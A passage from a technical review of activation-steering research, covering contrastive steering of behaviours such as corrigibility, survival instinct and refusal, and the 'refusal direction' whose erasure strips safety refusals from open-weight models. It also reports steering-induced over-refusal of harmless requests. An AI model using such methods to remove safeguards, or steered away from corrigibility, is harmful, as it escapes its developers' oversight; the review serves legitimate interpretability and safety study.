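| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
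| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Subtracting the vector lowered the probability for all seven behaviours, and adding it raised the probability for all but sycophancy, where it fell from 0.63 to 0.60. This result does not fit the paper's claim that CAA consistently steers multiple-choice answers for every behaviour tested. A change of 0.03 over 50 questions could be noise, but the probability also fell in the 7B model, from 0.69 to 0.62 with the vector added and to 0.54 with it subtracted.

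The label "survival instinct" is probably backwards. The system prompt meant to encourage this behaviour tells the model that it is happy to be turned off, and the score rose from 0.35 to 0.52. In a published example, adding the vector made the 7B model accept being unplugged, and subtracting it made the model refuse.

For five of the seven behaviours, combining the vector with the system prompt gave a higher score than either alone. For sycophancy and refusal, adding the vector slightly reduced the prompt's effect. When each was used alone, steering had the larger effect on four behaviours and the system prompt on three. The system prompts were single sentences, and Panickssery and colleagues note that more work on them might have produced better results.

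### Free answers, fine-tuning and side effects

In ordinary use, a model writes an answer instead of choosing a letter. Panickssery and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 rate the 7B model's free answers from 0 to 10 for how strongly they showed each behaviour. Adding the vector raised the score for corrigibility from 2.82 to 4.70, and subtracting it lowered the score to 2.30. The score for preferring immediate rewards rose from 1.65 to 4.38 with addition and fell to 0.20 with subtraction.

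For refusal and sycophancy, the free-text results differ from the multiple-choice results. The refusal vector moved the probability of the refusing answer between 0.42 and 0.89 in multiple-choice questions, but the rating of free-text answers stayed at about 4.6 whether the researchers added the vector, subtracted it or left it out. The sycophancy vector failed to increase sycophancy in multiple-choice answers but raised the rating of free-text answers from 0.58 to 1.26. Although the two tests agree for most of these behaviours, a multiple-choice test does not reliably predict how steering will affect a particular behaviour in free text.

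The researchers also fine-tuned the 7B model on the same questions. Fine-tuning for corrigibility affected free answers more than steering did (scores of 6.49 and 4.70), and combining the two gave 7.28. Steering could also override fine-tuning, as when a model fine-tuned to prefer later rewards scored 0.92 for immediate reward without the steering vector and 6.00 with it. But for refusal, adding the vector to the fine-tuned model lowered the score from 5.34 to 4.42.

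Fine-tuning for sycophancy reduced the sycophancy rating of free-text answers to zero, while steering increased it. The paper presents this as fine-tuning failing to generalise from multiple-choice questions to free text. However, the fine-tuned model gave the sycophantic answer to only 44 per cent of the multiple-choice test questions, so it had not learned the behaviour there either. The researchers did not optimise the training settings, and a better fine-tuned model would be harder for steering to beat.

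To look for side effects, the researchers gave the 13B model 570 questions from the general-knowledge exam MMLU, each with one correct and one incorrect option. Without steering, the model gave the correct option an average probability of 0.63. When they added or subtracted the vectors, this average ranged from 0.57 to 0.65, which they do not consider a significant change. But guessing would give 0.5, so the largest fall, from 0.63 to 0.57, removed nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing. That fall came from subtracting the hallucination vector, which one might do to make a model more accurate.

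Subtracting the sycophancy vector raised the average probability of the true answer on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 0.60 to 0.62, while adding the vector lowered it to 0.57. Subtraction may help where the model would otherwise repeat a misconception because the user is likely to hold it, but the differences are small.

All these tests used multipliers of 1 and −1. Adding the vector at every token limits how strong it can be without making the text worse, so Panickssery and colleagues suggest adding it at fewer tokens.

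### Questions that move the wrong way

An average over 50 questions can hide large differences between them. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested CAA on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions on topics such as political views, personality traits and attitudes to power.

They measured the logit difference between the matching and the opposite answer at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. They call the slope steerability. If the logit difference is −1 without steering and 1 with a multiplier of 1, the slope is 2. The probability of the matching answer, considering only the two options, then rises from 27 to 73 per cent. A negative slope means that adding the vector makes the behaviour less likely.

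The slopes varied widely within every dataset and included negative values. In several datasets, adding the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. Some datasets had two separate clusters of slopes, one of them negative.

If a vector affects the form of an answer as well as its content, we would expect the slopes to form two clusters. Suppose that a vector's effect on the behaviour contributes 0.5 to the slope, and that it also pushes the model towards the word "Yes" with a slope of 1. The total slope is 1.5 for questions where "Yes" is the answer that matches the behaviour, and −0.5 where "No" is, because there the push towards "Yes" is subtracted. With equal numbers of both kinds, the average slope is 0.5, so the vector looks mildly effective even though it has the wrong effect on half of the questions.

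Tan and colleagues found this kind of bias in some datasets, where much of the variation in how easily the models could be steered depended on whether the matching answer was A or B, or "Yes" or "No". Both models were generally easier to steer towards "Yes", but the favoured letter depended on the dataset. For example, steering towards B was easier on one set of corrigibility questions, and steering towards A was easier on a set about the model's awareness of being a language model.

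The researchers had balanced the letters and words in the training data, so the difference between A and B should have averaged out. The bias must therefore have another source, such as the way later layers respond to the vector when the options are in a different order. It also differs from models' well-known preference for one letter, which affects the answer before steering rather than how much steering changes it. In other datasets, the answer format explained little of the variation, most of which remains unexplained.

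Some behaviours hardly responded to steering. The researchers searched the layers again for the worst datasets and found the same best layer for almost all of them, so a badly chosen layer is not the reason. Datasets that were easy to steer in Llama were mostly also easy to steer in Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Because the two models differ in size, architecture and training data, this suggests that successful steering depends more on the behaviour and the questions than on the model.

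### Changes to the prompt

Tan and colleagues tested whether a vector still works when the prompt changes. They added sentences that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either in the system prompt or before the question. To discourage the belief that no humans are watching, for example, they added "You believe you are being watched by humans." In some tests, they computed the vector with an ordinary prompt and applied it with an altered one. In others, they computed it with a system prompt that encouraged the behaviour and applied it after a user message that discouraged it, or the reverse.

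Vectors that worked with the original prompt usually still worked after the prompt changed. Across 40 datasets, the rank correlation between the slopes before and after the change was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Despite these correlations, the vectors failed for several behaviours. The slopes were also lower on average after the change, particularly in Qwen.

Vectors tended to transfer better between two prompts when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both. The correlation between the difference in behaviour and the success of transfer was weak in Llama (−0.26) and somewhat stronger in Qwen (−0.46). If this pattern is general, it is a practical problem, because people usually want to steer a model towards something it does not already do.

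### Agreement among the difference vectors

CAA computes a difference vector for each question and then averages these vectors. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues reported in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) that steering works better when the vectors point in similar directions. The following example shows why, using two sets of four difference vectors, all of length 5.

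| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference vectors | (4, 3), (4, −3), (3, 4), (3, −4) | (4, 3), (4, −3), (−3, 4), (−3, −4) |
| Average, used as the steering vector | (3.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Cosine of each vector with the average | 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.8, −0.6, −0.6 |
| Mean cosine | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Movement along each question's own vector | 2.8, 2.8, 2.1, 2.1 | 0.4, 0.4, −0.3, −0.3 |

The vectors in set B largely cancel, so their average is a seventh as long as the average of set A. The set B average also points away from the difference vectors of two of its four questions. If the answer to a question depends on the activation's position along that question's own difference vector, steering with this average shifts the answers to those two questions in the wrong direction and the answers to the other two in the intended one.

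The average movement is positive in both sets, at 2.45 and 0.05. If the individual vectors have equal length, this average cannot be negative, because it equals the squared length of the steering vector divided by the length of an individual vector. A positive average is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour has its own direction, and the share of questions that move the wrong way is more informative.

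In a master's thesis that extends this work, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) measured how often steering shifted the answers of Llama 2 7B Chat in the wrong direction, using 36 of Tan and colleagues' datasets. This happened on about a third of all questions, and the share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets. Datasets with a higher mean cosine similarity had a larger average effect and fewer questions with shifts in the wrong direction.

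The lengths of the vectors confirm this pattern. The individual difference vectors were about twice as long as the average vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If the individual vectors are equally long, this ratio is 1 divided by the mean cosine, so the mean cosines would be about 0.5 and less than 0.25. The individual vectors' lengths varied by a similar amount, relative to their mean length, in easy and hard datasets. Disagreement in direction therefore seems to matter more than differences in how far each question's activation has to move.

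### Separation of the two classes

Success also depends on how well the activations for matching and opposite answers separate along the steering vector. Braun measured this by dividing the distance between the two class averages by the typical standard deviation within a class. If the averages are 1 and −1, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a ratio of 4, and a standard deviation of 2 gives a ratio of 1.

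Adding the steering vector once moves every activation for an opposite answer by 2, the distance between the averages. If the activations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the share of them beyond the midpoint between the averages rises from 2 to 98 per cent. With a standard deviation of 2, it rises only from 31 to 69 per cent. In Braun's data, a higher ratio of distance to standard deviation was associated with larger effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

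Braun also found that other linear classifiers, including logistic regression, could separate the two classes almost completely even in datasets where steering worked badly. However, he tested the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations he had trained them on, and a probe with 4,096 weights could separate those under almost any labelling. The experiment therefore cannot show whether such a probe would work on new questions, so it remains unclear whether a good probe can exist where steering fails.

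### Better agreement without better steering

If the failures occur because the difference vectors point in different directions, training prompts that align the vectors should help. Braun compared seven kinds of prompt, some of which included instructions or five worked examples that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. When the prompts had an instruction and no answer letter, the difference vectors were so closely aligned that, in most datasets, the average of ten was nearly identical to the average of 500.

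Yet these vectors did not steer better. No kind of prompt clearly outperformed the others, and for each kind, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on between 29 and 43 per cent of questions. One likely reason is that every pair for a given behaviour contained the same two instructions. Their wording adds the same component to every difference vector, which makes the vectors agree more whether or not that component affects the answer. Deception probes trained on pairs of instructions had a similar weakness.

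Braun acknowledges that all the test questions used the original method's format, which may have favoured vectors computed in that format. Still, vectors from different kinds of prompt succeeded and failed on much the same datasets, although their cosine similarities for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Agreement therefore helps predict which behaviours will respond to steering when the prompt format is fixed, but it is a poor criterion for choosing between formats.

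### The predictors in newer models

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested these predictors in six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their 38 datasets covered personality and opinions, safety, and the five kinds of truth from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. Besides the mean cosine, they used a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance of the activations within the two classes.

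Across datasets and layers, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated with steerability at 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model. The mean cosine did almost as well, at 0.63 to 0.82. When the researchers pooled the models and controlled for differences between datasets or between layers, the correlation for the signal-to-noise ratio was 0.74 in both cases. Two measures of the shape of the activations were more elaborate but predicted steerability less well. Before trying a vector, a researcher can therefore use simple statistics of the training activations to estimate whether it is likely to work.

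Part of this correlation probably follows from how the researchers define steerability, as the change in the logit difference per unit of the multiplier. They don't rescale the vectors to a common length before applying the multiplier. In the example above, the vector from set A is seven times as long as the one from set B, so the same multiplier would push the activations seven times as far even if the two directions were equally good. Rescaling all vectors to the same length would separate the effect of a vector's direction from the effect of its length.

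The evidence suggests that vector length is not the whole explanation. On the personality and opinion datasets, Bhattarai and Alhanai found that the full signal-to-noise ratio was a better predictor than either of its two components in five of the six models. Length is also less likely to explain Braun's result for questions that move the wrong way, because a longer vector makes an effect larger but does not normally reverse its sign.

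### Missing the direction or having none

To investigate why the measures predict success, Bhattarai and Alhanai created artificial activations with a known target direction. Each activation was the sum of this direction, which was stronger on average in the positive class, and 20 to 120 other directions with random strengths. They then computed the difference in means from 400 pairs and compared it with the target direction.

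The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the computed vector and the target direction. It correlated much more weakly with the number of other active directions (−0.33) and hardly at all with how much the directions overlapped (−0.01). The researchers conclude that a high ratio indicates that the averaging has found the behaviour's true direction.

Braun instead argues that behaviours with low agreement do not have a single direction in the model, so no fixed vector can steer them reliably. Bhattarai and Alhanai's artificial data cannot be used to test this, because they constructed it with a direction for every behaviour. A computed vector can therefore only be wrong by missing that direction.

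Braun's data suggest that random variation in the training questions is not the main problem. For most datasets, vectors computed from 150 pairs already had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs, so adding more would change them little, yet many of them steered badly. The remaining explanations are that the questions consistently pair the behaviour with something else, which averaging over more questions would not remove, or that the behaviour has no single direction. Both studies report correlations on multiple-choice questions, so neither can show which explanation is right.

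### The effect of model size

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, applied CAA to refusal in the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 Chat. They found that the largest effect at any layer decreased with size, and fitted the curve

y = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

where y is this largest effect and x is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives about 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B model and 0.08 for the 70B model. A curve with three adjustable constants can be made to fit three models closely, so the fit is not evidence that the same pattern holds for other sizes. Almost all of the decline is also between the two smaller models.

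Panickssery and colleagues' results for those two models show a similar decline. Subtracting the refusal vector reduced the probability of a refusing answer by 0.32 in the 7B model and 0.22 in the 13B model, while adding it raised the probability by 0.15 and 0.08. Ali and colleagues also found that subtracting had a larger effect than adding in all three models. They suggest that chat training has already pushed these models close to maximum refusal, which leaves more room for a decrease than for an increase.

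They propose that the effect declines with size because the additional computation in a larger model overwhelms the vector. A simpler possibility is that larger models need a larger multiplier, but the researchers left testing stronger vectors to future work. Jalal-Kamali's experiment with clarifying questions in Llama-3.3-70B showed that large models can respond to steering, although his strongest vector was about as long as the activation itself.

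### Steering compared with prompting

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark built on Google's Gemma 2 models, compared steering vectors with prompting, fine-tuning and other ways of making a model include a given concept in its answers to ordinary requests. Prompting was the most effective method, followed by fine-tuning. Difference in means was among the best methods for detecting a concept in text but not for steering towards it, which is another case where success as a probe did not extend to intervention.

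*AxBench* also included sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained without labels to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers can steer a model by strengthening one of these directions. On this benchmark, sparse autoencoders were not competitive with the best methods for either detection or steering.

These results make steering vectors less attractive for giving a model routine instructions, but they do not rule out other uses. Panickssery and colleagues propose using steering to look for unwanted behaviours that safety training has suppressed rather than removed. Ordinary prompts may fail to trigger such a behaviour, but if a small change to the activations does, it could also reappear when people use the model.

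## The refusal direction

Panickssery and colleagues derived a refusal vector from multiple-choice questions. The vector changed which option Llama 2 chose but had little effect on the model's written answers. Arditi and colleagues, including Panickssery, instead derived a vector from the contrast between harmful and harmless requests, and it had a much larger effect on written answers. They studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families.

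Chat models learn during fine-tuning to refuse requests on subjects as different as fraud and harassment. The April 2024 post *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* investigates whether all these refusals depend on a common internal state. The researchers first used activation patching to look for the attention heads and other components involved, but this gave them only a rough outline and little insight. They then proposed that many kinds of harmful request produce the same feature in the residual stream, and that the model refuses once this feature is present. If so, erasing the feature should stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

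"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" identifies a refusal direction in each of 13 models by computing differences in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions, then choosing one of these vectors for each model. The "single direction" in the title is therefore specific to each model.

### Erasing and adding the direction

The harmful test requests were 100 instructions from *JailbreakBench* (2024), a benchmark that covers ten kinds of misuse, including fraud, disinformation and invasion of privacy. Erasing the direction sharply reduced refusals. In Llama-3 8B, the share of replies counted as refusals fell from 95 to 1 per cent, and the share counted as safe fell from 97 to 15 per cent.

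Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions, such as a request for the health benefits of yoga. In an example from the post, Gemma 7B declined to list five books about machine learning because doing so "would be unethical and potentially harmful". The researchers added about as much of the direction as harmful requests produce, which makes the result more convincing than one that requires a shift far beyond the normal range, like the 15 standard deviations in inference-time intervention.

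Arditi and colleagues were not surprised that adding the direction worked, because other researchers had already added a harmfulness direction to Vicuna 13B and raised its refusals of harmless requests by 8 percentage points. Those researchers had not reported whether a direction could also stop refusals.

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) replicated the experiment and found a weaker effect. Erasing the direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 68 to 20 per cent, while refusals of harmless requests stayed at zero. These figures are not directly comparable with those for Llama-3 8B, because this model already answered about a third of the harmful requests without intervention. But a substantial share of refusals survived the erasure.

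### Scoring refusals and unsafe content

Arditi and colleagues scored each reply to a harmful request in two ways. For the refusal score, they checked whether the reply contained a phrase from a list of stock refusals, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI assistant". For the safety score, they used Llama Guard 2, a Meta classifier that reads the request and the reply and labels the reply safe or unsafe.

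Counting stock refusal phrases takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, but it misses refusals in unusual words, so an intervention that only stopped a model from writing "I'm sorry" would seem to have eliminated refusal. It also counts a reply as a refusal if the model apologises and then complies, and it cannot distinguish a useful answer from nonsense.

The safety score is a check on this. After the intervention on Llama-3 8B, the classifier labelled 15 of the 100 replies safe, but only 1 of the 100 contained a stock phrase. At least 14 of the safe replies therefore had no stock phrase. Some of them may have been refusals in other words, or answers that missed the point. The classifier labelled 85 replies unsafe, which is good evidence that the direction affects more than the wording.

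Estimates of phrase counting's accuracy vary widely. *JailbreakBench* compared several methods with the majority vote of three experts on 300 pairs of prompts and replies. Phrase counting agreed with the majority in 56.0 per cent of cases, and Llama Guard 2 in 87.7 per cent. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found that phrase counting agreed with human labels on 90.0 per cent of replies, and a trained classifier on 96.3 per cent.

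Much of this gap probably arises because the human labels measured different things. The experts for *JailbreakBench* judged whether the model had complied with a harmful request. A reply without a stock refusal phrase may still be harmless or incoherent, so the absence of such phrases is a poor test of compliance. Joad and colleagues' labels recorded whether the model had refused, which is closer to what phrase counting measures. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) also reports only a minor gap between phrase counting and human labels on harmful requests.

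Phrase matching that is accurate on ordinary replies may be less accurate after an intervention, because the intervention may change the wording it relies on. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports an example in Gemma-2-9B-IT, where erasing a set of sparse autoencoder features reduced the phrase-based refusal rate on prompts about the model itself from 100 to 35 per cent. When a language model judged the same replies, formal refusals fell only from 65 to 40 per cent, while deflections rose from 35 to 50 per cent. Gemma still refused or deflected in 90 per cent of cases, so the main change was in how it declined.

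### Necessary, sufficient and unique

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) summarises the 2024 result by calling the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal. The erasure experiment is evidence that the direction is necessary, and the addition experiment that it is sufficient.

The evidence that the direction is necessary covers only harmful requests. Models also refuse for other reasons, such as an incomplete question, and Joad and colleagues found that roughly 30 to 50 per cent of these refusals remained after they erased the safety direction. Even for harmful requests, "necessary" can be too strong, given the replication's 20 per cent.

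A direction can also pass both tests without being the one the model uses. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and the model refuses whenever the first is above 4. A harmful request produces (10, 0) and a harmless one (0, 0). The table shows the results of erasing each of three directions from the harmful activation, and of adding ten times each direction to the harmless one.

| Direction | Harmful request, direction erased | Harmless request, direction added |
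|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 0), answers | (10, 0), refuses |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (3.6, −4.8), answers | (8, 6), refuses |
| (0, 1) | (10, 0), refuses | (0, 10), answers |

The model in this example uses only the first number, so (1, 0) is the correct direction. But (0.8, 0.6), which is 37 degrees away, also passes both tests. The tests rule out directions that have nothing to do with refusal, such as (0, 1), but many other directions would pass.

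Arditi and colleagues chose each model's vector from many candidates according to its effect on refusal. They then tested the chosen vector on different instructions, so the result is not circular. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* treats this way of choosing as a strength, because a direction chosen only for how well it separates two classes might have no effect on the model's behaviour. But the result shows only that at least one effective direction exists, not that there are no others. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof, and *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) used a different search and found other directions that control refusal.

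In the April 2024 post, the researchers chose the vectors only for how well erasing them prevented refusals, so finding that the same vectors could also cause refusals was independent confirmation. The later paper considered only candidates that also caused some refusals, so the same finding adds less evidence there.

The post also reports that the first principal component of the activations was enough to separate harmful from harmless instructions, and that from a certain layer onward it coincided with the difference in means. The researchers called this strong evidence that refusal is one-dimensional, but any two groups of text whose activations are far enough apart should give the same result. Suppose the averages of two equally large groups are 10 units apart, and the variance within each group is 4 in every direction. The distance between the groups adds a variance of 25 along the line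 that connects their averages, so this line is the first principal component. The result therefore shows that harmful and harmless instructions differ mainly along one direction, but it doesn't show how many directions affect refusal.

### Harm or refusal

The data don't show whether the direction represents harm or refusal. Either would separate the harmful instructions from the harmless ones, because the model refuses most of the harmful instructions and answers most of the harmless ones. Jayabahu's game had the same problem when a probe was given only ally trials, where the secret bit and the expected answer always matched.

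Arditi and colleagues make no claim in their post about what the directions represent. They use the name "refusal direction" for convenience and say that the directions might represent harm, danger or something with no clear interpretation. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) uses the same kind of contrast but calls the result a harmfulness direction.

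Interventions also cannot easily distinguish a direction that represents harmfulness from one that represents refusal. If a model's representation of a request as harmful activates its representation of refusal, erasing either one would prevent the refusal, and adding either one would cause a refusal.

Some evidence suggests that the direction represents harm rather than refusal. Arditi and colleagues found that it also distinguishes harmful from harmless instructions in the base models, before chat training. This suggests that fine-tuning connected refusal to a representation the model already had. Training on ordinary text is more likely to produce a representation of harm than one of the model's own refusals. Gemma's objection that a list of books would be harmful also fits this explanation, although a model that has begun to refuse may just add the usual justification.

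Other evidence suggests that the direction tracks refusal rather than harmfulness. When researchers got a small Qwen model to comply with harmful requests by appending text to them, its activations moved much less far along the direction. If the direction tracked only how harmful the request was, we might expect it to stay active, since the request itself had not changed. But the added text could also have made the model worse at recognising harm. In earlier work on Vicuna 13B, by contrast, directions computed from harmful and harmless instructions still identified harmful requests when added text had reduced refusals.

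The two concepts can have separate directions. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of only 0.16 between the two directions in GPT-OSS.

### Other abilities and truthfulness

Arditi and colleagues tested the models on standard benchmarks to check whether erasing the direction had damaged them more generally. Most scores hardly changed. Llama-3 70B's score fell from 79.9 to 79.8 per cent on the MMLU exam and from 91.2 to 90.8 per cent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

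The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where scores fell in all 13 models. Llama-3 70B, for example, fell from 61.8 to 59.5 per cent, and Yi 34B from 55.4 to 51.9 per cent. The drops are small, but if each model were equally likely to improve or get worse, the chance of all 13 getting worse would be 1 in 8,192. That calculation assumes the models are independent, which is not quite true because they answered the same questions and some belong to the same family.

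The researchers point out that TruthfulQA covers subjects close to those that models refuse to discuss, such as conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation. A model less inclined to object to a request may also be less inclined to reject a false premise. The lower scores could therefore be a side effect of removing refusal rather than a loss of knowledge. The benchmark results alone are not enough to tell which, but in either case the direction affects more than whether a model refuses harmful requests.

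### What the result implies for safety training

Arditi and colleagues conclude that current safety fine-tuning is brittle. The models could still produce the content they had been trained to refuse, and removing one direction eliminated most refusals while leaving other abilities largely intact. They also show that permanently changing a model's weights can have the same effect.

This conclusion applies to models with public weights, whose vulnerability was already known. The researchers judged that publishing would add little risk because others had shown that cheap fine-tuning on harmful examples could undo safety training, and because base models without safety training were available for all 13 models. The experiment therefore adds more to the explanation of why refusal is easy to remove than to the evidence that it can be removed. Spreading refusal over many directions might defeat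 this intervention, but it would not by itself prevent someone from retraining the model.

Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, later wrote in a comment on the post that he had underestimated the demand. By then, the model-sharing site Hugging Face had about 5,000 models whose names indicated that they had been modified with an adaptation of the method. He attributes the method's popularity to its being easier and cheaper than fine-tuning, and to other people's good tutorials and software. He still thinks open models without safeguards would have been available anyway, and guesses that the paper's main impact was on research.

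Some of that research aims to make refusal more robust. *HARC* (2026) hypothesises that certain jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction whether or not the model still represents the request as harmful, and proposes training that couples the harm and refusal directions. If this works, it should help against prompts designed to suppress refusal. It is harder to protect a model from someone who can edit its weights, because that person can also undo the training.

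## Whether refusal has more than one direction

Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction was enough to control most refusals of harmful requests in each of the 13 models they studied. Their result leaves open whether other directions would work as well, whether the direction represents harm or refusal, and whether it covers refusals for other reasons.

### Cones of refusal directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues looked for regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. Like distributed alignment search, their method chooses directions by their effect on the output rather than by averaging activations.

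The regions they found are cones. A cone consists of all vectors of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the b's are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the weights λ are positive or zero, but not all zero. In two dimensions, with b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane where neither number is negative. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.8, −0.6). Negative weights are excluded because reversing a direction that increases refusal would tend to reduce it.

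Suppose a model refuses whenever the two numbers in its activation add up to more than 12. A harmful request produces (10, 10) and a harmless one (0, 0). For each direction, the table gives the sum after removing the direction from the harmful activation, and the sum after adding 14 times the direction (about the distance between the two activations) to the harmless one.

| Direction | In the cone | Harmful request, direction removed | Harmless request, direction added |
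|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Yes | 10, answers | 14, refuses |
| (0.6, 0.8) | Yes | 0.4, answers | 19.6, refuses |
| (0, 1) | Yes | 10, answers | 14, refuses |
| (0.8, −0.6) | No | 19.6, refuses | 2.8, answers |

Every direction in this cone controls refusal, although the model's decision depends on only one quantity, the sum. A cone therefore does not prove that a model has several separate refusal mechanisms.

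Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. They drew 256 random directions from each cone and measured each one's effect. The weakest directions had much less effect in cones with more dimensions, especially in the smaller Qwen models. They suggest that larger models have more room for distinct refusal directions, since an activation has 5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one. Because the effect weakens gradually as dimensions are added, five is not an exact count of refusal dimensions. There may also be refusal directions outside the cones.

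### Why perpendicular directions can still interact

The vectors b₁, b₂ and so on are perpendicular, so removing one from an activation doesn't change the activation's position along the others. But this holds only at the layer where we remove it, because later layers compute their output from the changed activation. Suppose the next layer adds the first number of an activation to the second, which turns (3, 1) into (3, 4). If we remove the direction (1, 0) beforehand, the activation becomes (0, 1), and the next layer leaves it unchanged. The removal therefore lowers the next layer's output along the perpendicular direction (0, 1) from 4 to 1.

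Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interaction between the difference in means and a refusal direction exactly perpendicular to it. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports that a direction for the model's persona also influences refusal, although its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model.

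Wollschläger and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter criterion. Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one doesn't change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction at any layer. They penalised violations during the search and found several directions that were nearly independent of the difference-in-means direction and of one another. Each additional direction tended to affect refusal less, but still more than random vectors did. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several directions together had a larger effect than removing one.

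The researchers conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. However, the two numbers in the example above would also pass this test if later layers left both unchanged, and removing both would lower the sum more than removing one. The result is good evidence that refusal has several inputs that hardly affect one another, but these inputs could still feed into a single decision. The researchers also acknowledge that using the same target responses for every direction may have kept their search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

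### Harmfulness and refusal

To separate harmfulness from refusal, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied the exceptions, which are harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. It collected these for three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2).

They examined activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the chat template, the fixed text between the instruction and the model's reply. At each token, they averaged the activations separately for refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones, then used cosine similarity to check which average the exceptions were closer to.

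| Exception | Closer average at the end of the instruction | Closer average at the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

At the end of the instruction, the activations group mainly by whether the request is harmful, and at the end of the template they group mainly by whether the model will refuse it. In Llama 2, the grouping by refusal appeared only in the later layers.

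Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction at the first of these tokens and a refusal direction at the second. The cosine similarity between the two directions averaged only about 0.1 in Llama 2. This is weak evidence that the concepts are separate, partly because taking the directions from different tokens could itself lower the cosine. Adding either direction could also make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the refusal rate reached 94 per cent with the harmfulness direction and 100 per cent with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction had a much smaller effect in the other two models.

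To separate the two effects, the researchers designed a task in which recognising harm should lead to agreement. After each request they added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could and "No" otherwise. The table summarises the results, which they report mainly for Qwen2. They found similar results in the other models.

| Request | Usual answer | Intervention | With the harmfulness direction | With the refusal direction |
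|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Add the direction | Shifts towards "Certainly" | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmful | Certainly | Subtract the direction | Shifts towards "No" | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

Of the two directions, only the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement of the request, which is much better evidence that they are distinct than their cosine similarity. It is less clear that the refusal direction represents refusal specifically. "No" is an ordinary answer in this task, and subtracting the direction on harmless requests tended to change "No" to "Certainly", so it may partly represent negative replies in general.

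A model may therefore represent a request as harmful without refusing it, or refuse a request that it represents as harmless. The first case does not explain every failure to refuse. Zhao and colleagues also classified requests by whether their activations at the end of the instruction were closer to the average for harmful requests or the average for harmless ones, averaging this comparison over all layers. Among harmful requests that the model had accepted, this method classified 94 per cent as harmful in Llama 2, but only 59 per cent in Llama 3 and 55 per cent in Qwen2. By this measure, the two newer models represented more than 40 per cent of these requests as harmless, though the true share could be lower because the threshold may not have been ideal.

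These results narrow the single-direction account but don't contradict it. One direction may still control refusal, but an activation's position along it does not reliably measure how harmful the model represents a request to be.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues computed a separate difference in means for each of 11 kinds of request that models decline. Six kinds concerned safety or content policy, such as hate speech or unqualified professional advice. Two involved things the model can't do, two covered requests that were incomplete or had no definite answer, and one consisted of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

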